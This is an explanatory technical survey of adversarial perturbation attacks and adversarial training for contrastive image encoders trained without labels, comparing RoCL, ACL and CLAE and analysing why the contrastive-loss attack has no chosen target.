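# Untargeted and pseudo-targeted gradient attacks on contrastive encoders trained without labels

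## Contrastive encoders and adversarial perturbations

A contrastive encoder is a neural network that learns to turn images into vectors without using labels. During training, it learns to give similar vectors to two randomly altered copies of the same image, and different vectors to other images. The vectors can then be used for other tasks, such as sorting photographs into classes. An adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice, can move an image's vector so far that any task relying on it fails.

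The usual remedy is adversarial training, which generates such perturbations during training and teaches the network to withstand them. If the training images have labels, the perturbation can push an image away from its true class (an untargeted attack) or towards a particular wrong class (a targeted attack). Neither is possible without labels, so most label-free methods push an image's vector away from that of its own altered copy, in whatever direction that leads. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments* (Wahed, Tabassum and Lourentzou, 2022) proposes grouping the images into clusters and using the cluster numbers as substitute labels to direct the attack, which it calls pseudo-targeted. It is not obvious that training against such attacks makes an encoder more robust than training against attacks with no direction.

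### How a contrastive encoder learns

The standard example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). Training starts from a batch of N unlabelled images. Random augmentation (cropping, resizing, colour distortion and blurring) produces two views of each image, which form a positive pair. The encoder f, a convolutional ResNet, turns each view into a vector h, its representation. A much smaller network, the projector g, turns h into a shorter vector z = g(h), and the training loss compares these z vectors.

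The colour distortion mattered a great deal. Chen and colleagues suspect that crops of the same photograph tend to share a range of colours, so without the distortion a network can match them by colour alone and learn little else.

After training, SimCLR discards the projector and keeps the encoder's output h, because a linear classifier is more than ten percentage points more accurate on h than on the projector's output z. The proposed explanation is that the projector removes information about whatever augmentation tends to change. In one test, a small network predicted an image's rotation with 67.6% accuracy from h but only 25.6% from z, where chance is 25%. An attack that uses the gradient of the training loss therefore backpropagates through a projector that the finished encoder no longer has.

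For a view i, the anchor, whose positive is view j, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1,\,k \neq i}^{2N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here z_i, z_j and z_k are the projector's outputs for the anchor, its positive and any view k. The function sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖) is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The temperature τ is a positive constant, and lowering it gives more weight to the most similar views. The sum runs over every view in the batch except the anchor, which are the one positive and the 2(N − 1) views of other images, called negatives. Training averages the loss over all positive pairs, with each view of a pair serving once as the anchor. Chen and colleagues call this loss NT-Xent, but it is also often called InfoNCE.

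The fraction is roughly the probability of picking the anchor's true partner out of all the other views. In a batch of two images with τ = 0.5, if the anchor has similarity 0.9 to its positive and 0.1 to both negatives, the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. If the similarity to the positive falls to 0.3 and the similarity to one negative rises to 0.6, the loss increases to 1.25.

The loss has no information about classes, so it pushes the anchor away from every other image. The images that belong to the anchor's class are false negatives. In a batch of 512 images, with two views of each, from a collection with ten equally common classes, each anchor has 1,022 negatives, and about 102 of them belong to its own class.

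Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, cite earlier work that partly attributes contrastive encoders' fragility to false negatives. They also tested seven self-supervised encoders, and MoCoV3 was the most robust. MoCoV3 was trained with a contrastive loss, so this result is evidence against the broader idea that contrastive learning itself causes the fragility.

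### Attacks on a classifier that has labels

An ordinary classifier with weights θ is given an image x whose true class is y. The cross-entropy loss L(θ, x, y) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to y, so it is high when the classifier is wrong. The attacker may change x only within a perturbation budget ε, usually 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. At that budget, each colour value of each pixel may change by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

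The standard way to spend that budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. It usually starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

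For each pixel value, the gradient ∇ gives the direction of change that raises the loss. Taking its sign discards the size, so every value moves by the same step α. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range B(x, ε). The method is called projected gradient descent, although the attack increases the loss. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) used steps of 0.007 with ε = 0.0314, so five steps can reach the edge from the original image.

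Nothing guarantees that this climb finds the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues checked by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses bunched tightly together with no outliers. They concluded that a network able to resist PGD should resist other attacks that rely on gradients. That conclusion supports their recipe for adversarial training:

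$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation δ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the perturbed images. 𝔼 is the average over the training data. In practice, each training step runs PGD on the current batch and then updates the weights using the perturbed images.

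Both formulas use the label y, and how an attack uses it determines whether the attack is targeted. Wahed and colleagues give the example of a cat. An untargeted attack raises the loss for "cat" and succeeds if the model gives any other answer. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, such as "dog", so in the PGD update "dog" replaces y and the plus sign becomes a minus.

The two attacks push in different directions even when they end in the same place. Suppose the classifier gives the photograph a probability of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for lorry, and write s for the raw score of each class before the scores become probabilities. Using the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out, the untargeted attack follows the sign of

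$$-0.3\,\nabla s_{\text{cat}} + 0.2\,\nabla s_{\text{dog}} + 0.1\,\nabla s_{\text{lorry}}$$

while the attack aimed at "dog" follows the sign of

$$-0.7\,\nabla s_{\text{cat}} + 0.8\,\nabla s_{\text{dog}} - 0.1\,\nabla s_{\text{lorry}}$$

The untargeted attack raises every wrong class at once, each in proportion to its current probability. It often moves towards "dog" because "dog" was the most probable wrong class. The targeted attack lowers "lorry" as well as "cat", but it would move towards "lorry" just as strongly if the attacker chose that as the target instead.

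### Measuring an encoder's robustness

An encoder trained without labels outputs vectors rather than classes, so measuring classification error requires adding a classifier. The simplest method, linear evaluation, freezes the encoder, trains a linear classifier on its representations of labelled clean images, and measures the accuracy of the two together. Robust linear evaluation, which Kim and colleagues proposed, also freezes the encoder but trains the classifier on adversarial images.

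The names for these evaluations vary between papers. Seo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Guided Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Contrastive Learning*, use the terms standard and adversarial linear fine-tuning, while *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022) uses "linear probing" for the version with clean images. The choice of evaluation affects the results. For the same encoder, Kim and colleagues got a PGD accuracy about seven points higher with robust linear evaluation than with ordinary linear evaluation, but accuracy on clean images was about three points lower.

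Papers in this area often report clean accuracy and PGD accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the classifier labels correctly. PGD accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a PGD attack, often of 20 steps, that uses the true labels and runs through the classifier and encoder together.

AutoAttack accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly under a stronger suite of attacks, which Croce and Hein assembled because PGD alone can overstate robustness. The suite contains two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction; and Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs and no gradients. FAB and one of the PGD versions are targeted, and each targets nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class in a ten-class problem.

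Four image collections supply most of the numbers:

| Collection | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing, 32 × 32 pixels |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing, 32 × 32 pixels |
| STL-10 | 10 | 5,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled for training, 96 × 96 pixels |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | larger photographs, usually cropped to 224 × 224 pixels |

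Seo and colleagues point out that STL-10's unlabelled images include bears, rabbits, trains and other things outside its ten labelled classes. This matters when clusters are used. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) notes that ImageNet-100 is a subset of the 1,000-class ImageNet collection. These datasets are modest by current standards, and Çağatan and colleagues attribute the reliance on small ones like CIFAR-10 to limited computing power.

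Kim and colleagues report that a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 scored 91.25% on clean images under linear evaluation but 0.63% under PGD at 8/255, below the 10% expected from random guessing. An ordinary classifier trained with labels on the same images fell from 92.82% to 0.00%, so the missing labels are not the cause. Adversarial training with labels and PGD examples raised the classifier's accuracy under the same attack to 44.50% but lowered its clean accuracy to 81.63%.

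Çağatan and colleagues report less severe results for SimCLR, with 68.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 32.1% under attack. But the second figure is an average over many attacks, including universal ones that apply a single fixed pattern to every image. Such an average can be fairly high even if the most damaging attack succeeds nearly every time.

### What goes missing without labels

If adversarial training works for classifiers, it is natural to try it on the encoder itself. However, the attack formulas require a label y, which is missing here. Without it, an untargeted attack has no correct class to move the image away from. A targeted attack is even harder, because there is no list of wrong classes to choose from and no way to know that a given target is wrong. It is also impossible to check afterwards whether the perturbed image has changed class.

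The first of these gaps is easier to fill. Even without labels, we know when two views came from the same image, and RoCL, the training method of Kim and colleagues, uses that fact where a classifier would use the label. Wrong answers are harder to identify with certainty. An attack could move the anchor towards any other image in the batch, but on CIFAR-10 about one in ten of these belongs to the anchor's class, and moving a cat towards another cat may not produce a mistake.

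How much this matters depends on the purpose of the attack. Someone testing a finished encoder can usually find labels for at least one task, attach a classifier and run PGD as usual, which is the procedure that produced the 0.63%. Attackers can also work without labels. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) studies untargeted attacks on publicly released encoders, including SimCLR, by attackers who do not know what task the encoder will be used for.

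An attacker who only wants to do damage does not seem to need a target. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked DINOv2, a newer self-supervised encoder that does not use SimCLR's loss, with a budget of only 3/255. PGD with labels reduced its accuracy on Pascal VOC photographs from 94.89% to 0.00%. For image search, they used no labels and pushed each image's vector away from that of its clean version, which reduced the score for finding matching pictures (mean average precision) from 84.46% to 0.46%.

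Training is the harder case, and most of the argument about targets concerns it. Labels are absent by design, and the attack has to run again on every batch as the encoder changes. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, adapted PGD to unlabelled images and used it both to measure encoders and to train them. A test attack is good if it exposes mistakes, but a training attack is good if the encoder trained on it later withstands other attacks, including ones that use labels. A training attack also has to use little compute. Kim and colleagues allowed seven steps per image in training and between 20 and 100 in testing.

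## Attacking an encoder by raising its contrastive loss

Three groups published much the same idea at NeurIPS 2020. The contrastive loss is high when the encoder confuses one image with another, so gradient ascent on that loss produces a perturbation without any class label. RoCL, Kim and colleagues' method, trains on such perturbations to make an encoder robust. So does ACL, introduced in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which is designed as preparation for later training with labels. CLAE, introduced in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples* (Ho and Vasconcelos, 2020), is instead meant to improve accuracy on clean images.

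### The RoCL attack

RoCL treats each image in the batch as a class of its own. The attack tries to make the encoder mistake one image for another, whatever the two images show, which is why it counts as an instance-level attack. For each image it runs as follows:

1. Augment the image twice at random, giving two views v and v′. The attack will change v and leave v′ alone.
2. Choose a starting point inside the perturbation budget around v, as in ordinary PGD.
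3. Compute the contrastive loss with the current version of v as the anchor, v′ as its positive and views of other images as negatives.
4. Take one PGD step on v to raise this loss, project back into the budget, and return to step 3.

As a formula, with V⁻ for the set of negatives and k for the step number, this is

$$v^{k+1} = \Pi_{B(v,\epsilon)}\big(v^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{v^{k}} L_{\text{con}}(v^{k};\{v'\};V^{-}))\big)$$

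This update is the same as the PGD update for classifiers, except that the contrastive loss replaces the cross-entropy loss and v′ replaces the label. In the two-image batch from the previous section, the change that raised the loss from 0.34 to 1.25 would count as a successful attack. Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the contrastive loss with three simpler distance measures, but none gave a higher PGD accuracy.

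The perturbation budget applies to the augmented view, not the original photograph, so cropping and colour distortion don't count towards it. Because each pass through the data draws new augmentations, the encoder receives a different perturbation of the same photograph every time.

### The perturbed view as an extra positive

An attack alone does not make anything robust. RoCL also has to teach the encoder that the perturbed view, v^adv, still shows the same image, and it does this by adding v^adv to the positives. The contrastive loss for an anchor with a set P of positives becomes

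$$L_{\text{con}}(v;P;V^{-}) = -\log\frac{\sum_{p\in P} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_v,z_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{p\in P} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_v,z_p)/\tau}+\sum_{n\in V^{-}} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_v,z_n)/\tau}}$$

and the full training loss has two terms:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{con}}(v;\{v',v^{adv}\};V^{-}) + \lambda\,L_{\text{con}}(v^{adv};\{v'\};V^{-})$$

In the first term the anchor is the clean view v, and training pulls it towards both v′ and v^adv. The two positives sit inside one sum, and differentiating the loss shows that each positive's share of the pull is proportional to its own exponential, so the one already closer to v gets more. With τ = 0.5 and similarities to v of 0.9 for v′ and 0.3 for v^adv, the perturbed view gets only 23% of the pull. This term therefore corrects effective perturbations rather weakly.

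The λ term makes the perturbed view the anchor and v′ its only positive, so the correction no longer competes with an easier one. But Kim and colleagues give the term a very small weight, λ = 1/256. In shorter runs of 500 epochs (passes through the training data), that value gave a PGD accuracy of 38.05%, against 35.12% with λ = 1/16 and 37.24% with λ = 1/512.

### What RoCL achieved on CIFAR-10

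For the main experiments, Kim and colleagues trained the encoder for 1,000 epochs with batches of 512 images, which took 41.7 hours on two RTX 2080 graphics cards. They then compared it with two supervised methods, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, which also penalises differences between a classifier's outputs on an image and on its perturbed version. All the PGD figures below use a budget of 8/255.

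| Method | Final classifier trained on | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 PGD | ResNet-50 clean | ResNet-50 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | clean images | 83.71 | 40.27 | 85.99 | 43.56 |
| RoCL | adversarial images | 80.43 | 47.69 | 80.79 | 45.33 |
| Supervised adversarial training | adversarial images, with the whole network | 81.63 | 44.50 | 84.03 | 46.76 |
| TRADES | clean and adversarial images, with the whole network | 77.03 | 48.01 | 82.10 | 53.49 |

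An undefended SimCLR encoder scored 0.63% under the same attack, so RoCL's 40.27% was a large gain for an encoder trained without labels. Whether RoCL matches supervised training depends on the evaluation method and the network. On ResNet-18, robust linear evaluation puts it three points above supervised adversarial training, but the final classifier in that test learns from labelled adversarial images. On the larger ResNet-50, RoCL loses this advantage, and TRADES, a supervised method, leads it by eight points.

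RoCL was more accurate than supervised adversarial training against some kinds of perturbation that it had not been trained on. When the attack limited the sum of all pixel changes (the l1 norm) to 12, RoCL kept 76.17% accuracy and supervised adversarial training 55.74%. When the limit was on the Euclidean length of the change (the l2 norm), supervised training was ahead at 0.25, with 72.26% to RoCL's 66.39%, but RoCL was ahead at 0.5, with 63.82% to 59.26%. An l2 budget of 0.25 lowered RoCL's accuracy by 17 points, and doubling the budget lowered it by less than three more, so the attack may not have used the larger budget well.

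The perturbations also transferred to other models. Kim and colleagues built them without labels against a RoCL encoder and its projector, then tested them on the classifier from supervised adversarial training. Its accuracy fell to 47.25%, compared with 69.83% under perturbations built with labels against RoCL and a linear classifier. This gap is weaker evidence for the label-free attack than it appears, because doubling the budget did not lower the accuracy further (47.42%). Something other than the perturbation probably accounts for part of the drop. The instance-level attack normally starts from an augmented view, and cropping or recolouring could by itself reduce a classifier's accuracy.

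Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, credit Kim and colleagues with pioneering the use of the contrastive loss to build perturbations, and list later work that applied the approach to other self-supervised methods, including MoCo, SwAV and BYOL. By 2026, Seo and colleagues had reached 54.09% accuracy under PGD attack with a ResNet-18 and a classifier trained on clean images. This was nearly 14 points above RoCL, at almost the same clean accuracy. Their training took about 13 hours on a single GPU.

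The recipe may not give 40% when other researchers use it. Ghofrani and Jamshidi's baseline was an adversarially trained SimCLR, also a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a training budget of 8/255. It scored 72.86% on clean images and 16.81% under PGD. They used five attack steps and 500 epochs, while RoCL used seven steps and 1,000 epochs. The shorter training is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because Kim and colleagues' 500-epoch runs with different values of λ all scored between 35% and 39%.

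### Which view to move away from

The attack moves the perturbed view's vector away from that of a reference image. Kim and colleagues call this the "target" image, which is confusing because an attack usually moves towards its target. They compared two reference images. Using the original, unaugmented image gave 87.96% clean accuracy and 36.6% PGD accuracy. Using the second augmented view, v′, gave 83.71% and 40.27%, which became RoCL's headline result.

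They concluded that the method works well with either reference because both images have the same identity. But the choice of reference changed both accuracies by about four points, in opposite directions, and four points is also the gap between RoCL with a clean classifier and supervised adversarial training. The ranking of the two references also changed with the budget. At 16/255, the original image gave 11.78% and the second view 9.55%.

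In a further test with 500-epoch runs, the attack moved away either from v′ or from the clean copy of v itself. At the same time, Kim and colleagues varied the positive in the λ term in the same way:

| Attack moves away from | Positive in the λ term | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| v′ | v′ | 82.79 | 36.71 |
| v′ | v | 81.47 | 29.97 |
| v | v′ | 82.43 | 34.93 |
| v | v | 81.96 | 30.99 |

Changing the attack's reference changed PGD accuracy by less than two points. Changing the positive in the λ term changed it by four to seven points, even though that term's weight is below 0.01. The training command that Kim and colleagues published with their code uses v′ for both. In this experiment, how the training loss used the perturbed view mattered more than which reference the attack used. If a later method changes both at once, its gain may not come from the attack.

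### ACL and its separate statistics for perturbed images

RoCL perturbs one view and leaves the other unchanged. Jiang and colleagues tried three arrangements. Adversarial-to-standard perturbs one view of each pair, as RoCL does. Adversarial-to-adversarial uses PGD to perturb both views at once and push them apart. Dual stream, the version usually meant by "ACL", uses both the clean pair and a pair with both views perturbed, so each image contributes four views.

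For two clean views v and v′, dual stream runs five steps of PGD to find

$$\delta,\delta' = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty,\,\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \ell(v+\delta,\;v'+\delta';\;\theta,\theta_{adv})$$

and then trains the encoder to lower

$$L_{\text{ACL}} = \ell(v,v';\theta,\theta_{clean}) + \alpha\,\ell(v+\delta,\;v'+\delta';\;\theta,\theta_{adv})$$

Here ℓ is the NT-Xent loss, α is now a loss weight rather than a step size, and θ is the set of parameters that both terms share. Jiang and colleagues set α to 1. The clean term is the SimCLR loss, and the adversarial term is the same loss on the highest-loss pair the attack found. DynACL, the method of *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023), later replaced the equal weights with ones that shift from the clean term to the adversarial term during training.

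θ_clean and θ_adv refer to batch normalisation, a standard layer in networks such as ResNet. For each feature, the layer subtracts the mean over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, and rescales the result with two learned numbers. It also keeps running averages of the mean and standard deviation for use after training. Clean and perturbed images produce features with different means and spreads, so a single layer that handles both will fit neither well. ACL therefore uses dual batch normalisation, a technique from supervised learning in which clean and perturbed images share convolutional weights but have separate batch-normalisation parameters.

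Jiang and colleagues mainly tested ACL as pre-training. They took the finished encoder, added a classifier and trained the whole network further with labels and adversarial images, using the TRADES loss. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the different starting points led to these final accuracies:

| Starting point | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 79.90 | 49.36 |
| SimCLR, no perturbations | 81.57 | 49.97 |
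| Both views perturbed | 78.68 | 50.12 |
| One view perturbed | 80.82 | 52.11 |
| Dual stream | 82.19 | 52.82 |

Perturbing both views and keeping no clean pair lowered clean accuracy below that of a network with no pre-training. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to requiring agreement only in the worst case, which they say is too aggressive and degrades the features. Dual stream scored best on both measures, but its lead over random weights is modest because the later adversarial training supplies most of the robustness.

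ACL pre-training helped much more when labels were scarce. In one experiment, only 1% of the training images had labels, and a classifier trained on that 1% predicted labels for the rest. Adversarial training on all the images then reached 50.67% PGD accuracy with ACL pre-training and 30.46% without it. RoCL pre-training gave less consistent results. When Kim and colleagues followed it with ordinary adversarial training, the ResNet-18 reached 40.77%, compared with 44.50% when trained from scratch, while the ResNet-50 reached 50.60%, compared with 46.76% from scratch.

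Dual batch normalisation had a bigger effect than the choice of which views to perturb. When dual stream used a single set of batch normalisation parameters for all images, its accuracy after the later training dropped to 73.15% on clean images and 40.10% under PGD, both well below the accuracies of a network that started from random weights.

Dual batch normalisation also means that a finished ACL encoder has two sets of batch normalisation parameters, and the user has to pick one. Jiang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on clean images, once with each set. The clean parameters gave 91.02% accuracy on clean images and 0.20% under PGD attack, while the adversarial parameters gave 79.76% and 30.31%. Training the linear classifier on adversarial images raised the PGD accuracy to 44.22% with the adversarial parameters, but only to 0.28% with the clean ones. The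 convolutional weights were identical throughout, so whether the encoder is fragile or fairly robust depends on how the batch normalisation layers rescale the features. Seo and colleagues still used ACL's dual batch normalisation in 2026.

These frozen-encoder results look worse than RoCL's 40.27% and 47.69%, but each group ran its own training and attacks, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence of which method is better.

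### CLAE and harder negatives

Ho and Vasconcelos wanted more difficult training examples, and they state that robustness was not their goal. Most of SimCLR's negatives are easy to tell apart from the anchor, so the encoder learns little from them. Ho and Vasconcelos proposed using an attack to make the negatives harder.

It rests on a different reading of the contrastive loss. A linear classifier scores an image by multiplying its vector with one weight vector per class. The contrastive loss does the same thing, except that the "weight vectors" are the vectors of the other views in the batch. CLAE perturbs the images that supply those weights and leaves the anchors alone. If ℓ_i is the contrastive loss of anchor i, the perturbed version of view x_k is

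$$x_k^{adv} = x_k + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_{x_k}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ell_i\Big)$$

where B is the number of images in the batch. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which spends the whole budget in one step and so needs only one extra gradient computation.

The main difference between CLAE and RoCL is that CLAE perturbs each view to raise the total loss of all anchors in the batch, while RoCL raises only the loss of that view's own anchor. In a batch of 256, the view x_k is the positive for one anchor and a negative for the other 255, so the perturbation moves it away from its own anchor and towards the anchors of other images. Training adds a contrastive loss on these perturbed views to the usual loss on clean pairs. Like ACL, CLAE keeps separate batch-normalisation layers for clean and perturbed images.

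Clean accuracy improved, but mostly by small amounts. With SimCLR, a linear classifier and ε = 0.03 (just under 8/255), it rose from 83.27% to 83.32% on CIFAR-10, from 53.79% to 55.52% on CIFAR-100, and from 40.11% to 41.62% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 difference is well within the variation between runs. An encoder trained with CLAE on ImageNet-100 also did better than SimCLR on seven of eight other datasets, usually by about one point. Perhaps more practically, CLAE reached 54% on CIFAR-100 with batches of 64, slightly more than SimCLR reached with batches of 256.

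When Ho and Vasconcelos replaced FGSM with PGD, a stronger attack, the encoder still beat SimCLR on CIFAR-100, but by a slightly smaller margin. That makes sense for their purpose, since a useful training example only has to be difficult, not the worst possible. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how to train a robust encoder.

Ho and Vasconcelos found that the perturbations reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on the encoder by only 20%, much less than they expected from attacks with labels. Part of the reason may be that the attack took a single step. When Çağatan and colleagues attacked a SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-10 using labels, it kept 37.86% accuracy under one version of FGSM, which takes one step, and 0.03% under one version of PGD, which takes several. But Ho and Vasconcelos point to the loss. A classifier's weight vectors stay fairly stable from one training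 step to the next, while the contrastive loss instead uses the vectors of whichever images are in the batch. The gradient therefore pushes the same photograph in a different direction when the other images in its batch change.

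## Why the contrastive attack has no chosen target

An attack that raises the contrastive loss moves the anchor away from its positive. The gradient of the loss determines the direction, since no one has chosen a target.

### The gradient with respect to the anchor

Scale every projector output to length 1, so that the cosine similarity of two views is the dot product of their vectors. Write z for the anchor's vector, z_p for the positive's and z_n for a negative's. The loss for this anchor is then

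$$L = -\frac{z\cdot z_p}{\tau} + \log\Big(e^{z\cdot z_p/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{z\cdot z_n/\tau}\Big)$$

The first term contributes −z_p/τ to the gradient. The logarithm contributes a weighted average of all the other vectors, also divided by τ, in which view k has the softmax weight

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z\cdot z_k/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z_p/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{z\cdot z_n/\tau}}$$

These weights add up to 1, so the positive's weight is 1 minus the total weight of the negatives. Substituting that leaves

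$$\nabla_z L = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{n} q_n\,(z_n - z_p)$$

Each term of the gradient is a vector from the positive to one negative. Gradient ascent follows the weighted sum of these vectors, so the anchor moves away from the positive and towards a mixture of whichever negatives are in the batch, with the most weight on those most similar to the anchor.

*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) derives the same weights to study training, and *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) writes the gradient in an equivalent form, as the positive minus one weighted average of the negatives. Training descends this gradient and an attack climbs it, so the negatives that training pushes away hardest pull hardest on the anchor during an attack.

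The change in the pixels follows this arrow only roughly. The anchor's vector has length 1, so only the part of the gradient tangent to the unit sphere can move it. Keeping only that part replaces each z_k with z_k − (z·z_k)z, which is shorter for views very similar to the anchor, so those views have slightly less influence. Backpropagation then carries the gradient through the projector and the encoder. PGD keeps only the gradient's signs, so common factors such as 1/τ don't affect the attack.

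### A cat pulled towards another cat

Suppose the anchor is a photograph of a cat, its similarity to its positive is 0.9, and the batch has three negatives: a different cat, a dog and a lorry. The table gives each negative's share of the total pull, which is its q_n divided by the sum of the three q_n values.

| Negative | Similarity to the anchor | Share at τ = 0.5 | Share at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
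| Another cat (a false negative) | 0.6 | 57% | 95% |
| Dog | 0.3 | 31% | 5% |
| Lorry | −0.2 | 12% | under 0.1% |

Kim and colleagues trained RoCL at τ = 0.5, where the other cat accounts for 57% of the pull, or about 53% after allowing for the surface of the sphere.

Now suppose the attack swaps the two cats' similarities to the anchor, so that the positive's falls to 0.6 and the other cat's rises to 0.9, while those of the dog and the lorry stay the same. At τ = 0.5 the loss rises from 0.67 to 1.27. This is a success for an instance-level attack, because the anchor is now closest to the wrong photograph. But nobody chose the direction of the attack, and because that photograph also shows a cat, a linear classifier trained later would probably still label the anchor "cat".

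An example with only three negatives makes the problem look worse than it usually is. In RoCL's CIFAR-10 batches, only about a tenth of the negatives are false. If each false negative had a similarity of 0.5 to the anchor and every other negative had a similarity of 0.1, the false negatives would together account for 20% of the pull at τ = 0.5. That is twice their share of the negatives, but most of the pull would still be toward other classes. At τ = 0.1, they would account for 86%.

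The temperature therefore affects how much each negative counts. Wang and Liu show that as it approaches zero, only the nearest negative affects the loss, and as it grows without limit, every negative counts equally. They also warn that an anchor's nearest neighbours are very likely to show similar things. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, an encoder trained at τ = 0.07 spread the images more evenly, while one trained at τ = 0.2 kept similar images in local groups. An attack could use a higher temperature than training does to shift some of the pull away from near neighbours.

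The loss does not correct for false negatives. Wang and Liu give an example with four images on a sphere, where two images swap places along with their augmented copies. The swap leaves the loss unchanged, even though only one of the two arrangements keeps related images together.

### What "untargeted" means without labels

Wahed and colleagues argue that attacks such as RoCL's are untargeted because the gradient raises the contrastive loss between views of the same image "without any target class in mind". They add that these attacks ignore natural groupings of images, and that the perturbations may not generalise well to later tasks.

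The attack has no target class, but every vector in its gradient ends at a negative. The derivation therefore does not support the contrast in the paper's diagram of earlier methods, which shows the attack acting only on the positive pair and presents movement towards negatives as something the paper's own method adds. The paper's loss leaves the positive out of the denominator, but this changes only the length of the gradient, so its sign and the PGD step stay the same.

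In fact, the attack closely resembles ordinary untargeted PGD. Write s for the anchor's similarity to each view. In the example at τ = 0.5, the attack follows the sign of

$$-0.49\,\nabla s_{\text{positive}} + 0.28\,\nabla s_{\text{other cat}} + 0.15\,\nabla s_{\text{dog}} + 0.06\,\nabla s_{\text{lorry}}$$

where the gradients are now with respect to the pixels. The untargeted attack on a classifier had the same form, with class scores in place of similarities. Supervised adversarial training works well with that attack, so the mere absence of a target cannot be the problem.

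For a classifier given an image of a cat, every class other than "cat" is wrong, and the list of wrong classes never changes. A contrastive batch supplies a new list of wrong answers at every training step, and some of them are also cats. Without labels, an attack is untargeted if its loss specifies what the anchor should move away from but lets the batch determine where it moves. The main reason to choose a target is then to find more reliable wrong answers.

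Using more negatives does not seem to help. In 500-epoch runs, Kim and colleagues got a PGD accuracy of about 37% with batches of 256 images, 38.05% with 512 and 34.98% with 1,024. The best weight for the λ term depended on the batch size, so the drop at 1,024 may partly reflect a poorly chosen weight. A larger batch also increases false and true negatives in the same proportion.

### False negatives as a cause of fragile encoders

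False negatives may do harm even when nobody attacks the encoder during training. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest explanation. Training pushes every image away from every other, including those of its own class, so the images end up spread evenly over the sphere. Each class is then wide and the gaps between classes are narrow, so many images lie close enough to a class boundary for a small perturbation to push them over it.

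One experiment compared ResNet-50 encoders trained on CIFAR-10 with a contrastive loss, with and without labels. With labels, images of the same class counted as positives. The average distance between classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class with labels, and 1.19 times without them. Under AutoAttack with a very small budget of 1/255, accuracy was 24.3% with labels and 13.7% without. A classifier trained with cross-entropy scored only 18.6%, so the contrastive form of the loss probably doesn't explain the low accuracy without labels. However, using labels both removes false negatives and adds new positives, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

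Gupta and colleagues also compared published ImageNet encoders, including some trained without negatives. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack at 0.25/255:

| Network | Training method | Uses negatives | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | no | 16.16 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | yes | 4.41 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | no | 10.81 |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | no | 17.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | no | 46.99 |
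| ViT-B/16 | MoCoV3 | yes | 27.88 |
| ViT-B/16 | DINO | no | 51.46 |

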